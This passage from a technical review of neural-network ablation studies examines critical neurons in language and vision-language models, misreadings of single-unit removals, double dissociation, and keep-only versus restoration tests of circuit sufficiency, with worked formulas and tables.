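Removing each of the four neurons separately raises the loss by a total of 0.09 nats, while removing them together raises it by about 126 times as much. Removing the last of the four adds at least 11 nats regardless of which neuron is last, so neither the order of removal within the set nor the exponential used to compute perplexity can explain the collapse. The four neurons form a near-perfect k-of-n system, in which any one of them keeps the model running. This differs from reports of a single "super weight", a parameter whose removal does severe damage by itself.

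The results are less clear-cut in the other model, Llama-3.2-3B, where zeroing one particular set of three of the four neurons more than doubles perplexity, from 13.5 to 30.2. Zeroing one of the four neurons alone lowers perplexity very slightly, to 13.44, so its separate removal loss would suggest that it is mildly harmful. But zeroing the same neuron after the other three raises perplexity from 18.6 to 386,563.

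Qin and colleagues report every subset only for these two models. For the others, the evidence for a sharp transition is a curve from removing neurons in a single order. The stopping rule guarantees that perplexity rises more than tenfold by the end of that order, but not that it rises in a large jump. In Qwen2.5-32B, removing 45 neurons raised perplexity on a standard text collection from 7.4 to 101, a fourteenfold increase. In Gemma-7B, removing three neurons raised it from 10 to about 6 × 10²¹. Both results are given the same label, although only the one in Gemma-7B is clearly a collapse.

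The order of removal also affects whether perplexity rises sharply. In three models of about 70 billion parameters, Qin and colleagues removed up to 1,000 neurons at random, in order of activation size, or in order of gradient, and perplexity rose only modestly. They reasonably conclude that their own ranking is better at finding the neurons that matter. But a smooth curve under random removal is no evidence against a threshold, because in a network with a million neurons, 1,000 random ones would include a given set of three about once in a billion draws.

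The effect of the zeroing is less clear. A model that gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity equal to the size of its vocabulary, a few hundred thousand at most, so a perplexity of 10²¹ means that the damaged model is extremely confident in wrong tokens. A loss of information alone probably couldn't produce that. It looks more like spoofing, the effect of a misleading replacement value. The ranking makes spoofing more likely because it measures absolute changes in activation, which favours neurons with large activations. If such a neuron's activation is normally near some large value, setting it to zero is a drastic change.

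Qin and colleagues repeated some removals at three levels of numerical precision and got almost the same perplexities. This rules out rounding errors as the cause of the collapse, but it does not test whether the replacement value matters. Replacing the critical neurons' activations with their averages would be a simple and more informative test. If the collapse disappeared, the original removals would have shown that the later layers depend on a roughly constant signal, not that these neurons produce language.

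After the removals, the three large models scored zero on all seven tests, including GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with four options each. Random guessing would earn about 25 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, so a score of zero suggests that the models no longer produced recognisable answers. It doesn't show whether they also lost their knowledge of science.

### The same test on vision-language models

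*Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) applied a similar procedure to two 7-billion-parameter models that describe images. In LLaVA-1.5, zeroing five neurons in one part of the MLP blocks was enough to cause collapse for all ten kinds of object tested, after which the model produced only the token that ends a text. In InstructBLIP, the number needed ranged from 1,200 for pictures of cars to 10,600 for pictures of trains.

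Lu and colleagues ranked LLaVA's neurons by activation size alone and InstructBLIP's by activation multiplied by gradient. Because both the model and the ranking method changed, the results don't establish that InstructBLIP is hundreds of times more robust. A better ranking might make it collapse after far fewer neurons are removed. This is a serious possibility because, in experiments by Qin and colleagues, one ranking led to collapse after a few neurons were removed, while another led to only mild damage after a thousand.

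The definition of collapse also favours sudden collapse. Lu and colleagues required perplexity to rise on average at least tenfold since the previous step, and a low score for how well the description matched the image. A model that declined steadily into nonsense, with less than a tenfold rise at each step, would never meet the first condition. But each step for InstructBLIP removed another 100 neurons, so a steady rise of only 2.3 per cent per neuron would multiply perplexity by about ten over one step.

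The damage still accelerates somewhat in these data. For pictures of dogs, InstructBLIP collapsed after losing 3,100 neurons, when its perplexity was 79 times its original value. Removing the last 100 multiplied perplexity by at least ten, so removing the first 3,000 multiplied it by at most about eight. Lu and colleagues also describe two stages, in which the model's wording deteriorates before its output breaks down entirely. So the damage isn't proportional to the number of neurons removed, but it doesn't all occur at a single threshold either.

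### Larger removals that do less damage

On average, damage can be roughly proportional to the summed contributions of the components removed, though not to their number. In the model he studied in most detail, Oskin removed the 4, 16 or 64 components that contributed most to a predicted token, and the token's logit fell by 42, 50 and 47 per cent of their summed contributions, respectively. These losses are about half what simple addition predicts, because the remaining components compensate for the rest.

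Individual predictions are less orderly. Oskin removed the top component, then the top two, and so on, checking after each removal whether the model still predicted the same token. In four models, with 32 to 39 predictions each, between 11 and 28 per cent of predictions changed after a smaller removal but returned to the original token after a larger one.

His explanation is that components lower in the ranking take input from those above them. Removing the first ten therefore changes what the eleventh does, so removing it at that point can have a different effect from removing it from the intact network. Additive effects alone could sometimes produce the same result, since he ranked components by their support for the original token, and one of them might support a rival token even more. Tracking the original token's margin over that rival at every step would show how often each explanation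 applies.

Because of these reversals, a quick way to find the smallest removal that changes a prediction can give the wrong answer. The method is to try removing half the ranked list, then a quarter or three quarters, and keep halving. It is reliable only if a prediction that has changed stays changed as more components are removed. Oskin found that it gave the right number for 84 to 100 per cent of predictions, depending on the model, and overshot by as many as 25 components. The median over predictions looked normal, so a summary table wouldn't have revealed the problem.

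*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) states the missing assumption precisely. Call a set of components faithful if the network still behaves as required when only that set is intact. Faithfulness is monotonic if

$$C \text{ is faithful and } C \subseteq C' \;\Rightarrow\; C' \text{ is faithful}$$

so that adding components never breaks a working set. In terms of removal, if taking out some set breaks the behaviour, taking out any larger set breaks it too. Oskin's restored predictions are direct violations.

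Many searches for a minimal circuit remove components one at a time and stop when removing any one of those left would break the behaviour. With monotonicity, no smaller subset of the result can work either, and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* proves this guarantee for its own search. Without monotonicity, removing A might break the behaviour, removing B might break it, and removing both might leave it intact. The search would then keep two components that the task doesn't need. The paper also proves that requiring the circuit to work across suitable ranges of inputs and replacement values, instead of a single choice of each, can restore monotonicity.

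The clearest reversal comes from very small networks. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, trained transformers to look up values in a list of key-value pairs. Each query showed a key and one of two markers. Marker A meant the network should look up that key, and marker B meant it should first translate the key into another by a fixed rule. Khemais then deleted the directions in a component's output that differed between the two kinds of query.

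In one of five trained networks, deleting this signal from one attention head made the network translate nearly every key. It gave the translated key's value on 93 per cent of marker-A queries, where this was a mistake, and answered 96.3 per cent of marker-B queries correctly. Deleting the signal from both that head and the MLP in its layer made the network take nearly every key literally instead. It then answered 99.7 per cent of marker-A queries correctly but wrongly took the key literally on 97.7 per cent of marker-B queries.

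Khemais attributes the reversal to a probable interaction, in which the MLP reads what the head writes and so changes its own output when the head's signal is gone. The result comes from a single network on an artificial task, so it shows that such a reversal can happen, but not how common it is. The reversal would also be easy to miss in a plot of average accuracy. In a test with equal numbers of both markers, that average could be at most about 52 per cent after the smaller removal and 51 per cent after the larger one, so deleting the MLP's signal would appear to have almost no effect.

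## How single-unit results are misread

Researchers can measure the removal loss of a single unit, such as a neuron or a channel, accurately and still draw conclusions about the unit that the measurement doesn't support. They may say that the unit matters because it responds selectively, that a function is located in it because the task fails without it, or that removing it damages only one ability. When different removals disrupt different abilities, they may also conclude that each ability has its own module.

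### Selective units and important units

Some units in image classifiers respond strongly to one kind of picture and weakly to everything else. It is natural to assume that a network depends on its cat-detecting unit, at least for recognising cats. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether selective units matter more than others. They studied a fully connected network that reads handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten categories), and a 50-layer one trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. For each unit they calculated

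$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\text{max}} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\text{max}} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

where μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that excites it most, and μ_rest is its average over all the other classes. A unit that averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else scores 0.5, and a unit that is active only for cats scores 1.

They then set each unit's activation to zero and measured how much worse the network did on test images. In the digit network, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was close to zero, at 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing a more selective unit tended to do less damage. Most of this correlation came from the early layers, and in the later layers selectivity didn't predict damage. In a summary for general readers, *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, Morcos and Barrett (2018) wrote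 that "cat neurons" were no more important than neurons with no obvious preference.

Selectivity describes what makes a unit respond, but the damage from removing the unit depends on how later layers use its response and whether other units supply the same information. For example, a unit that responds only to cats but has outgoing weights of zero would have a selectivity of 1 and a removal loss of 0.

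The result also depends on whether accuracy is measured overall or for each class. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, ran a similar experiment but recorded the accuracy on each class separately. They trained two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet18, on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. One unit in the AlexNet trained on Places responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15.

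The test set has the same number of pictures in each class, so the overall drop is the average of the class drops:

$$\text{overall drop} = \frac{1}{365} \sum_{c=1}^{365} \text{drop}_c$$

Youth hostels and bedrooms together contribute 38/365, or about 0.1 points, half of the overall drop. Even if removing a unit cut accuracy on one class from 100% to zero, overall accuracy would fall by only 0.27 points.

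When Zhou and colleagues removed single units from the network's last convolutional layer, more than half of the removals lowered accuracy on some class by over 10 points. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. Removing more selective units tended to do more damage to the worst-hit class but less damage overall. Morcos and colleagues had also found less overall damage, so the two papers' results are compatible. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, counts the earlier result among the evidence that the selectivity of single neurons matters far less than neuroscientists have assumed. That seems too strong as a general conclusion, because selectivity is a fairly good guide to a unit's effect on particular classes, even though it is a poor guide to the effect on average performance.

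The accuracy drop in the worst-hit class can overstate a unit's effect, because researchers pick that class for having the largest drop. Even if removing a unit only shuffled the network's errors at random, some of the 365 classes would lose accuracy by chance. With 200 test pictures per class, a drop of 23 points is 46 pictures, which is very unlikely to be due to chance, but smaller drops could more easily be. Zhou and colleagues therefore ran a control in which they rotated the layer's activation space at random, deleted one of the resulting directions, and rotated back. Deleting random directions caused smaller worst-class drops than removing real units did. Choosing the worst class on half of the pictures and measuring its drop on the other half would remove the remaining bias.

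They also tried to predict which class removing a unit would hurt most. Using selectivity, a simple classifier fitted to units from three trained networks predicted the right class for 38 per cent of the units in two other networks. With 365 classes to choose from, this is good evidence that the pattern is real, but the classifier was still wrong for most units.

### Measures that predict the damage

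Selectivity is a property of one unit considered alone, so it can't take redundancy into account. Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon observables*, propose a measure that does. Let I(X; Y) be the information that all the neurons X in a layer jointly carry about the label Y, and let X₋ᵢ be the layer without neuron i. The neuron's vulnerability is

$$v_i = \frac{I(X_i;\, Y \mid X_{-i})}{I(X;\, Y)}$$

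The numerator is the information that neuron i adds once the values of all the other neurons are known. If two neurons are exact copies, each has a vulnerability of zero, even if it carries a lot of information about the label.

Gutknecht and colleagues trained ten small networks, each with three hidden layers of five neurons, to recognize handwritten digits. They set each of the 150 neurons to zero in turn and compared the fall in accuracy with several measures of importance. The table gives the rank correlations within each layer.

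| Measure | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Size of incoming weights | 0.36 | −0.25 | 0.27 |
| Size of outgoing weights | 0.12 | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Spread of activation | 0.40 | −0.25 | 0.20 |
| Average size of activation | 0.24 | −0.20 | 0.29 |
| Activation times gradient | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Only vulnerability had a statistically significant correlation in all three layers. The weights were poor predictors, which conflicts with earlier work. Meyes and colleagues found that the distribution of a unit's incoming weights indicates its importance, and Zhou and colleagues found that the sum of a unit's absolute weights predicts both overall and worst-class damage. The networks differ too much in size and design for these results to show which measure is better in general. The comparison also did not include class selectivity.

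Even a perfect estimate of vulnerability would not predict the damage exactly. Gutknecht and colleagues show that, if the score is the network's average prediction loss (cross-entropy), the increase from removing neuron i splits into two parts:

$$\Delta \text{loss}_i = v_i\, I(X;\, Y) + \Delta \text{mismatch}_i$$

The first part, vulnerability, is information that the layer has lost altogether. Mismatch is the extra loss from later layers not making the best use of the information they receive, and removing a neuron usually increases it. Removing a neuron with zero vulnerability can therefore still cause damage, because the later layers' weights are fixed and depend on its signal. The image channels that Safaai and colleagues reconstructed from other channels are probably an example.

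Vulnerability also depends heavily on training. Gutknecht and colleagues trained additional networks while silencing one randomly chosen neuron in a layer at every step. The layer's vulnerability fell about a hundredfold, and removing one of its neurons lowered accuracy by less than 0.3 points on average, compared with 2.8 to 16.9 points in the ordinary networks. Both kinds of network classified digits about equally well when intact. So a small loss after removal may be better evidence about the neighbouring neurons than about the removed one.

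The measure may not extend well to larger networks. In a network that compresses and reconstructs pictures of faces, with up to 2,048 activations in a layer, vulnerability was practically zero in every layer, so it could not be used to rank units. Any damage from removing a single unit would have to come from mismatch.

### Necessary parts and the location of a function

If a task fails when a part is removed, the task depends on that part, but the failure does not by itself show that the part performs the task. The biologist Yuri Lazebnik made fun of confusing the two, as Brown (2014) recounts in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*. In his example, someone who wants to understand radios cuts a single transistor out of each of a hundred radios, hears a peculiar buzz, and concludes that the transistor is necessary for normal sound. The conclusion is true but explains almost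 nothing about how a radio works.

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, ran a version of this experiment on a system whose workings engineers know completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, a 3,510-transistor processor used in several early home computers and closely matching the one in Atari's game console. They disabled transistors one at a time and checked whether the chip could still start the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

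Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect on the games, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three. That leaves at most 385 whose removal stopped only one or two games. A researcher who knew nothing else about the chip might conclude that some of these are Donkey Kong transistors. Jonas and Kording call the finding "grossly misleading", because the transistors implement simple operations, such as parts of an adder, that aren't specific to any game. Removing a transistor can stop one game and not another simply because only the first needs that operation.

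Removing any one of the 1,560 transistors that all the games need causes a 100 per cent loss on Donkey Kong, but the game can't be located in every one of them. Removal alone doesn't show whether a part is necessary because it performs the computation or because it supplies something the computation depends on, as a power cable does.

A chip may exaggerate how often a single part of a neural network is indispensable, because nobody trained the chip and it tolerates damage poorly. Lindsay argues that artificial networks are better for testing the methods of neuroscience, partly because they share more properties with brains. But researchers have found indispensable parts in language models too, such as a few critical neurons or the single parameter known as a super weight.

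A super weight is unlikely to be where a language model's abilities are located. A 16-bit parameter can take at most 65,536 values, so it can't contain a vocabulary or a body of facts. Its value is also the same for every input, so it can't carry information about the current question. The severe damage from removing it is better evidence that much of the later computation relies on a signal that the parameter scales.

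Changing such weights isn't necessarily a good way to change what a model can do. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) describes experiments that train only the top 100 to 8,192 super weights and freeze all the other parameters. Another version also trains the eight neighbours of each super weight in its matrix. The paper's title calls selective training a failure. This is only indirect evidence about where a model stores information, since a weight might store something useful and still be hard to train in isolation.

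Several controls can narrow down what a necessary part does. The easiest is to test the same removal on unrelated tasks. If it ruins all of them, the result gives no reason to assign the part to any one task. Jonas and Kording suggest simplifying the task so that it involves fewer supporting functions, for example by having the chip repeat the same arithmetic operation at every step. In a neural network, researchers can also replace a unit's activation with its value on another input. Suppose that removing a unit stops a model from naming the capital of France. If the unit encodes which country the question is about, inserting its value from a question about Italy should push the answer towards Rome. If it instead supplies a constant signal that later layers depend on, its value will be about the same for both questions, so the swap will change very little.

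### Specific damage and random units

A researcher who removes selected units and sees the network's grammar get worse may conclude that those units are specialised for grammar. The minimum control is to remove the same number of randomly chosen units, because grammar may get somewhat worse whichever units are removed.

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues included this control in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025). They tested seven language models, with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters, on 67 grammatical phenomena, such as agreement between subject and verb. For each phenomenon, they used 1,000 pairs of minimally different sentences, one grammatical and one not, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

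A unit in this study is one coordinate of the residual stream after one layer. Kryvosheieva and colleagues used half of the pairs to select the 1 per cent of units whose activation size differed most reliably between the two kinds of sentence. They then set those units to zero and tested the model on the other half of the pairs. They repeated the experiment with larger and smaller sets of units, and with a different replacement value. The table gives the average fall in accuracy, in percentage points.

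| Units removed | Replacement value | Selected units | Random units | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | zero | 5.34 | 0.97 | 4.37 |
| 1% | zero | 7.61 | 1.68 | 5.93 |
| 5% | zero | 15.17 | 12.72 | 2.45 |
| 1% | average | 7.88 | 5.82 | 2.06 |

In the main experiment, removing the selected units did about four and a half times as much damage as removing random ones, measured on sentences that were not used to select the units. But in the last row, removing random units did nearly three quarters as much damage as removing the selected ones. Someone who saw only the 7.88 could easily attribute all of the damage to grammar.

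The last row needs some care, though. Kryvosheieva and colleagues report replacing every removed unit's value with a single average over all units in all layers, whereas an ordinary mean ablation uses each unit's own average. In five of the seven models this single average was almost exactly zero, so the procedure barely differed from zero ablation and random removals should have done about the same damage. If so, the rise in the seven-model average from 1.68 to 5.82 points must come mainly from GPT-2 XL and Gemma, where the damage from random units would have to increase by about 29 points combined. The likely cause is an unsuitable replacement value. Using each unit's own average would be a better test, and reporting the random control for every model would show whether this explanation is right.

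The averages also hide large differences between models in the main experiment. Removing the selected 1 per cent of units lowered the score by 20.91 points in Gemma and 12.72 in Mistral, but by only 0.76 in DeepSeek, less than the average drop from removing random units. The mean drop across the five models other than Gemma and Mistral was 3.9 points. The evidence that the selected units support grammatical judgements is therefore strong for Gemma and Mistral and weaker for the other five.

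A random set may also be too easy a comparison. The selection favours certain layers, such as the final ones for subject-verb agreement, while random units are spread over the whole network. A stricter control would match the random units to the selected ones by layer and typical activation size, much as Gong and colleagues matched their random sets of heads by depth and by the damage that removing them caused.

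Even a matched control would establish only that these units matter more than others for grammar. "Specific" can also mean that grammar suffers more than other abilities. Let U be the selected units, R the matched random units, and L the loss on a grammatical task g or on some other task o. Both meanings are covered by

$$\text{specificity} = \bigl[L_g(U) - L_g(R)\bigr] - \bigl[L_o(U) - L_o(R)\bigr]$$

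If removing the selected units lowered scores on both grammar and arithmetic by 7.6 points, and removing random units lowered both by 1.7, the specificity would be zero. The units would be important, but not for grammar in particular. The two tasks also need comparable scores, because a difference in points means little if one task is near chance.

The paper's title refers to a result that does not depend on the ablations. The sets of units selected for different kinds of agreement overlap by 15 to 23 per cent, compared with 6 to 8 per cent between agreement and other phenomena. Kryvosheieva and colleagues say that further interventions are needed to show how much the shared units matter for agreement.

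### Double dissociation

If removing part A of a network disrupts one task but spares a second, and removing part B does the opposite, the result is a double dissociation. Neuropsychologists have long used this pattern in brain-damaged patients to argue that two abilities depend on separate systems.

It is worth looking for both halves of the pattern because a single dissociation can occur even when two tasks share everything. Suppose that both tasks draw on one general capacity, which is 10 in the intact system. The first task is harder and fails when capacity drops below 6, while the second fails only below 3. A lesion that leaves a capacity of 4 disrupts only the first task, and no lesion can disrupt only the second. A double dissociation therefore rules out this explanation.

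It doesn't rule out every explanation without separate modules. Take two components A and B that both contribute to both tasks. Let a and b be 1 when the component is intact and 0 when it is gone, and let the logit margins be

$$m_1 = 3a + b - 1.5, \qquad m_2 = a + 3b - 1.5$$

The network answers correctly when the margin is positive.

| Removed | Margin, task 1 | Margin, task 2 | Correct answers |
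|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.5 | 2.5 | both tasks |
| A | −0.5 | 1.5 | task 2 only |
| B | 1.5 | −0.5 | task 1 only |

This is a perfect double dissociation when scored by accuracy. But each removal lowers the margin on both tasks, by 3 points on one and 1 point on the other, so neither component belongs to a single task. The double dissociation correctly detects that the components differ in how much they contribute to each task, but it is a mistake to conclude that the network is divided by task.

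The microprocessor can produce the same pattern. If removing one transistor stops only Donkey Kong and removing another stops only Space Invaders, the two results form a double dissociation, yet the chip contains no module for either game. The games are programs that use the same general-purpose parts in different ways.

Searching through many units makes it more likely that an apparent double dissociation will turn up by chance. Suppose removing any one of 1,000 units affects two tasks equally, but sampling error makes the measured difference between the two losses vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. The most extreme unit in each direction will then show a difference of about 6.5 points, and the pair will look like a double dissociation. Researchers can guard against this by choosing the two units on one set of test items and measuring their effects on another.

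A double dissociation supports separate modules to the extent that it would occur more often with them than without them. It would be fairly strong evidence if a researcher chose two removals in advance and each nearly abolished a different task while leaving the other task's margin unchanged, since heavily shared parts would rarely produce that pattern. A pair found by searching thousands of removals and scored by accuracy is weak evidence, because such pairs turn up with or without separate modules.

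### What the bed unit establishes

The unit that responds to beds shows how much a single-unit experiment can establish. Removing it most harms the classes for places where one would expect to see beds, and removing random directions in the same layer does less harm to individual classes. This supports the causal claim that the trained network uses this unit to recognise scenes with beds. The unit's response to beds alone could not have established that, because a network may contain a signal that it never uses.

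The experiment doesn't show that the unit is a youth-hostel detector, since removing it also lowers accuracy on bedrooms, or that it accounts for 23 per cent of the network's ability to recognise youth hostels. Zhou and colleagues also removed the units that mattered most to a class one after another, choosing the most damaging unit each time. Accuracy on the class fell by about 28 points on average after five removals and by more than 40 after ten. For some classes, accuracy became very low only after 10 to 15 removals.

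The claim also concerns only one set of trained weights. Zhou and colleagues trained another version of the network while randomly silencing half of the channels in its last convolutional layer. This version was only 2 per cent less accurate, but removing a single unit from that layer reduced accuracy on the worst-affected class by much less than before, while removing one from the preceding layer reduced it by more.

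## Self-sufficiency

Removing the bed unit makes a network worse at recognising bedrooms, but the unit couldn't recognise a bedroom by itself. It needs the layers that supply its input and the layers that turn its output into an answer. Researchers sometimes claim that a set of components can produce a behaviour without the others. To support the claim, they leave that set intact and disable or corrupt the rest.

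### Three readings

On the keep-only reading, a set S is self-sufficient if it still performs when the experimenter ablates everything else, so that v(S) is close to v(N).

On the restoration reading, the experimenter runs the network on a corrupted input, a prompt altered so that the original answer no longer follows, and overwrites the outputs of S with their values from the original, clean prompt. S is self-sufficient if the network then gives the original answer.

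On the extraction reading, S would produce the behaviour if someone copied it out of the network and ran it alone.

A reader who hears that some heads "solve the task by themselves" probably imagines extraction, but the usual experiments test the other two readings. Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion I2 — Sufficiency*, a companion to the online checklist on necessity, accepts either a keep-only score of at least 70 per cent of the intact network's performance or a recovery of at least 70 per cent, where

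$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{restored score} - \text{corrupted score}}{\text{clean score} - \text{corrupted score}}$$

If the margin for "John" is 3 on the clean prompt, −3 on a corrupted prompt in which John is the repeated name, and 1.5 after restoration, the recovery is 4.5/6, or 75 per cent.

The rest of the network helps S in both experiments, though in different ways.

| | Keep-only test | Restoration | Extraction |
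|---|---|---|---|
| Components before S | ablated | intact during the clean run that produced the restored values | absent |
| Components after S | ablated | running normally | absent |
| Token vectors and final conversion to logits | in place | in place | absent |
| Constant signals from other components | depends on the replacement values | in place | absent |

In a keep-only test, the kept set still receives the token vectors, the ablated components still send their replacement values, and the network still converts the final stream into logits. For example, the head described earlier adds 100 to the stream on every input, and mean ablation leaves that 100 in place. A kept set that relies on the 100 therefore performs well in the test, but it might fail if someone extracted it without the 100.

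The replacement values in mean ablation never change, so S, these constants, the token vectors, the normalisation steps and the final conversion together form a complete program that would run alone. A good keep-only score shows that this program works, but not that S would work without the rest of it.

### Restoring the final state

Mechanistic Validity concludes that if restoring a component reproduces the behaviour, the component "is doing the relevant computation directly". A simple case shows why this doesn't follow.

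Let h(x) be the residual stream after the last layer on a clean input x, and let U be the final normalisation and conversion to logits, so that the network's output is U(h(x)). If we run the network on a corrupted input x′ but replace h(x′) with h(x), the output is U(h(x)), the same as on the clean input, so recovery is 100 per cent. This holds for every prompt and every network, including one with random weights, provided the clean and corrupted scores differ.

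The final state, though, is the sum of everything the network wrote to the stream during the clean run, so restoring it inserts the finished result of the earlier computation. Suppose the first layer of a small network adds two numbers, the second multiplies the sum by a third number, and the last passes the product on unchanged. Restoring the last layer's output recovers the answer completely. But keeping only the last layer and replacing the outputs of the other two with constants makes the network output the same number for every input.

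Restoring the token vectors at the start of the network also gives 100 per cent recovery, because the network then runs on the clean prompt. So does restoring the whole stream after any layer. Full recovery shows that the restored values carry the information that distinguishes the two prompts, in a form that later layers can use. This is informative for a single head, where full recovery isn't guaranteed in advance, but it doesn't show which components computed the information or which ones use it to produce the output.

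*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* points out that restoration lets the clean signal pass through components outside S, which can then complete the task. For example, restoring three early heads might bring back the right name only because later heads outside S read the restored signal and copy the name. A keep-only test prevents this. It also makes S recompute its outputs from the current input, whereas restoration supplies them precomputed. A restoration result therefore can't replace a keep-only result.

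### A keep-only test is a joint removal

Disabling everything except S is the same as removing every component outside S, a set written N∖S. Its joint loss is L(N∖S) = v(N) − v(S), by the definition of a removal loss. Rearranging gives

$$v(S) = v(N) - L(N \setminus S)$$

so a keep-only test is a removal experiment, usually a very large one. Splitting the joint loss into single losses and interactions shows what the score depends on:

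$$v(S) = v(N) - \sum_{i \notin S} L(i) - \sum_{\substack{T \subseteq N \setminus S \\ |T| \ge 2}} I(T)$$

The right-hand side does not include the removal loss of any member of S. If removing a head lowers the margin by 60 per cent, we therefore cannot infer how well that head performs alone unless we also know how the components interact. Measuring the single losses of all the components outside S is not enough either, because their interactions matter too. The 118 heads of GPT-2 small outside the circuit for the Mary-and-John task have about 3 × 10³⁵ interactions among them. A single keep-only test measures the sum of all their losses and interactions, but no number of single removals can replace it. In the three-component additive, quorum and spare systems, every single removal lowers the score by 3, but a component alone scores 3, 0 and 6 respectively.

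The identity also lets us calculate keep-only scores from published removal experiments. In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' experiment, removing all 144 heads lowered the margin by 3.68, and removing only the 118 outside the circuit lowered it by 1.44. The circuit alone therefore scores 3.68 − 1.44 = 2.24 points more than the network with no heads, which is 61 per cent of what all the heads add.

Removing all of S at once tests whether it is necessary, and removing everything else at once tests whether it is sufficient. Neither result determines the other. For example, if either of two components can do the task alone, each is sufficient but not necessary, whereas if the task needs both, each is necessary but not sufficient.

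### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, work out which components each kind of experiment will miss. They distinguish three ways a component can combine the inputs it receives from several others. An AND gate needs all of its inputs, an OR gate needs only one, and in an ADDER gate each input contributes separately.

Their toy model has two attention heads with fixed outputs. Both heads output 1, except in the ADDER gate, where they output 1 and 1.5. Each gate applies a function to x, the sum of the two outputs: max(0, x − 1) for AND, 1 − max(0, 1 − x) for OR, and max(0, x) for ADDER. Removal turns off one head in the intact model, and restoration turns one head back on in a model where both are off.

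| Gate | Both heads | First head only | Second head only | Neither | Loss from removing the first head | Gain from restoring the first head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Removing one input at a time in a clean run detects both inputs to an AND gate but neither input to an OR gate, because the other input keeps the OR gate on. Restoring one input at a time in a corrupted run detects both inputs to an OR gate but neither input to an AND gate, because the AND gate stays off while the other input is missing. Both experiments detect the inputs to an ADDER gate.

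A search that makes its removals permanent does slightly better on OR gates. It leaves out the first head because removing it changes nothing. Removing the second head then turns the gate off, so the search keeps that one. It therefore finds only one of the two heads, whichever it tests second. A method that estimates effects from gradients finds neither, because the function is flat when both heads are on.

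These blind spots affect which circuit looks best. Suppose a network's score is the output of an AND gate fed by A₁ and A₂ plus the output of an OR gate fed by A₃ and A₄, with each gate contributing 1.

| Set | Score when only this set is intact | Score when only this set is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A₁, A₂, A₃ | 2 | 1 |
| A₁, A₃, A₄ | 1 | 0 |
| All four | 2 | 0 |

The first set is a smallest possible set that preserves the full score by itself, and the second is a smallest possible set whose removal destroys that score. Each does only half as well on the other test. A researcher who looks for the smallest sufficient circuit will therefore leave out part of every OR gate, including backups like those in GPT-2 small. Chen and colleagues call a circuit complete if the network performs badly without it. This is easier to measure than Wang and colleagues' version, which compares the circuit with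 the whole network after every possible further removal.

Their remedy is to run both experiments. They applied it to GPT-2 small with three existing methods for finding circuits, on the Mary-and-John task, a task comparing years, and a task making pronouns agree. They labelled a connection AND if only removal found it, OR if only restoration found it, and ADDER if both did. To check the labels on the Mary-and-John task, they removed one or two connections to the same receiver, 30 times for each receiver. The results matched the definitions. Removing two AND connections changed the output about as much as removing one. Removing one OR connection changed it very little, and removing two ADDER connections changed it much more than removing one.

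Removing a circuit found by combining the two experiments did more damage to the network than removing a circuit of the same size found by removal alone, at sizes from 100 to 5,000 connections. The combined method also gave more consistent results. On the Mary-and-John task, two 5,000-connection circuits found from different random starts differed in 510 fewer connections with the combined method when the researchers used a learned on-off mask, and in 127 fewer when they searched connection by connection. This improvement is modest, since two such circuits could differ in as many as 10,000 connections.

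When only the circuit was kept, combined circuits matched the intact network about as well as circuits found by removal alone, and circuits found by restoration alone did worse. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the combined circuits' lack of improvement as a limitation, but their theory predicts it. One connection per OR gate is enough to preserve the output, so adding the others can't improve the score on this test.

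The labels also depend on each method's cutoff. If the circuit found by removal is much larger than the one found by restoration, many ADDER connections will appear only in the removal circuit and be mislabeled AND. The researchers reduce this problem by comparing circuits of equal size, but equal sizes may not be right.

Even removal and restoration experiments together miss some components. For example, a system might work whenever at least two of its three components are intact. Removing one from the intact system has no effect, and neither does restoring one when all three are off, so neither experiment would show that any of the three matters. Logically, the system is an OR of three ANDs, but experiments on one component at a time can't detect this structure.

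### Random subsets that also suffice

In some layers, a behaviour has a huge number of sufficient sets, not just the handful that backups and OR gates might suggest. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) found this in image classifiers. They randomly chose 20 per cent of the 2,048 neurons in the second-to-last layer of a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads only those neurons, to sort the small pictures of CIFAR-10. Its accuracy was within 5 per cent of that of a probe trained on the whole layer.

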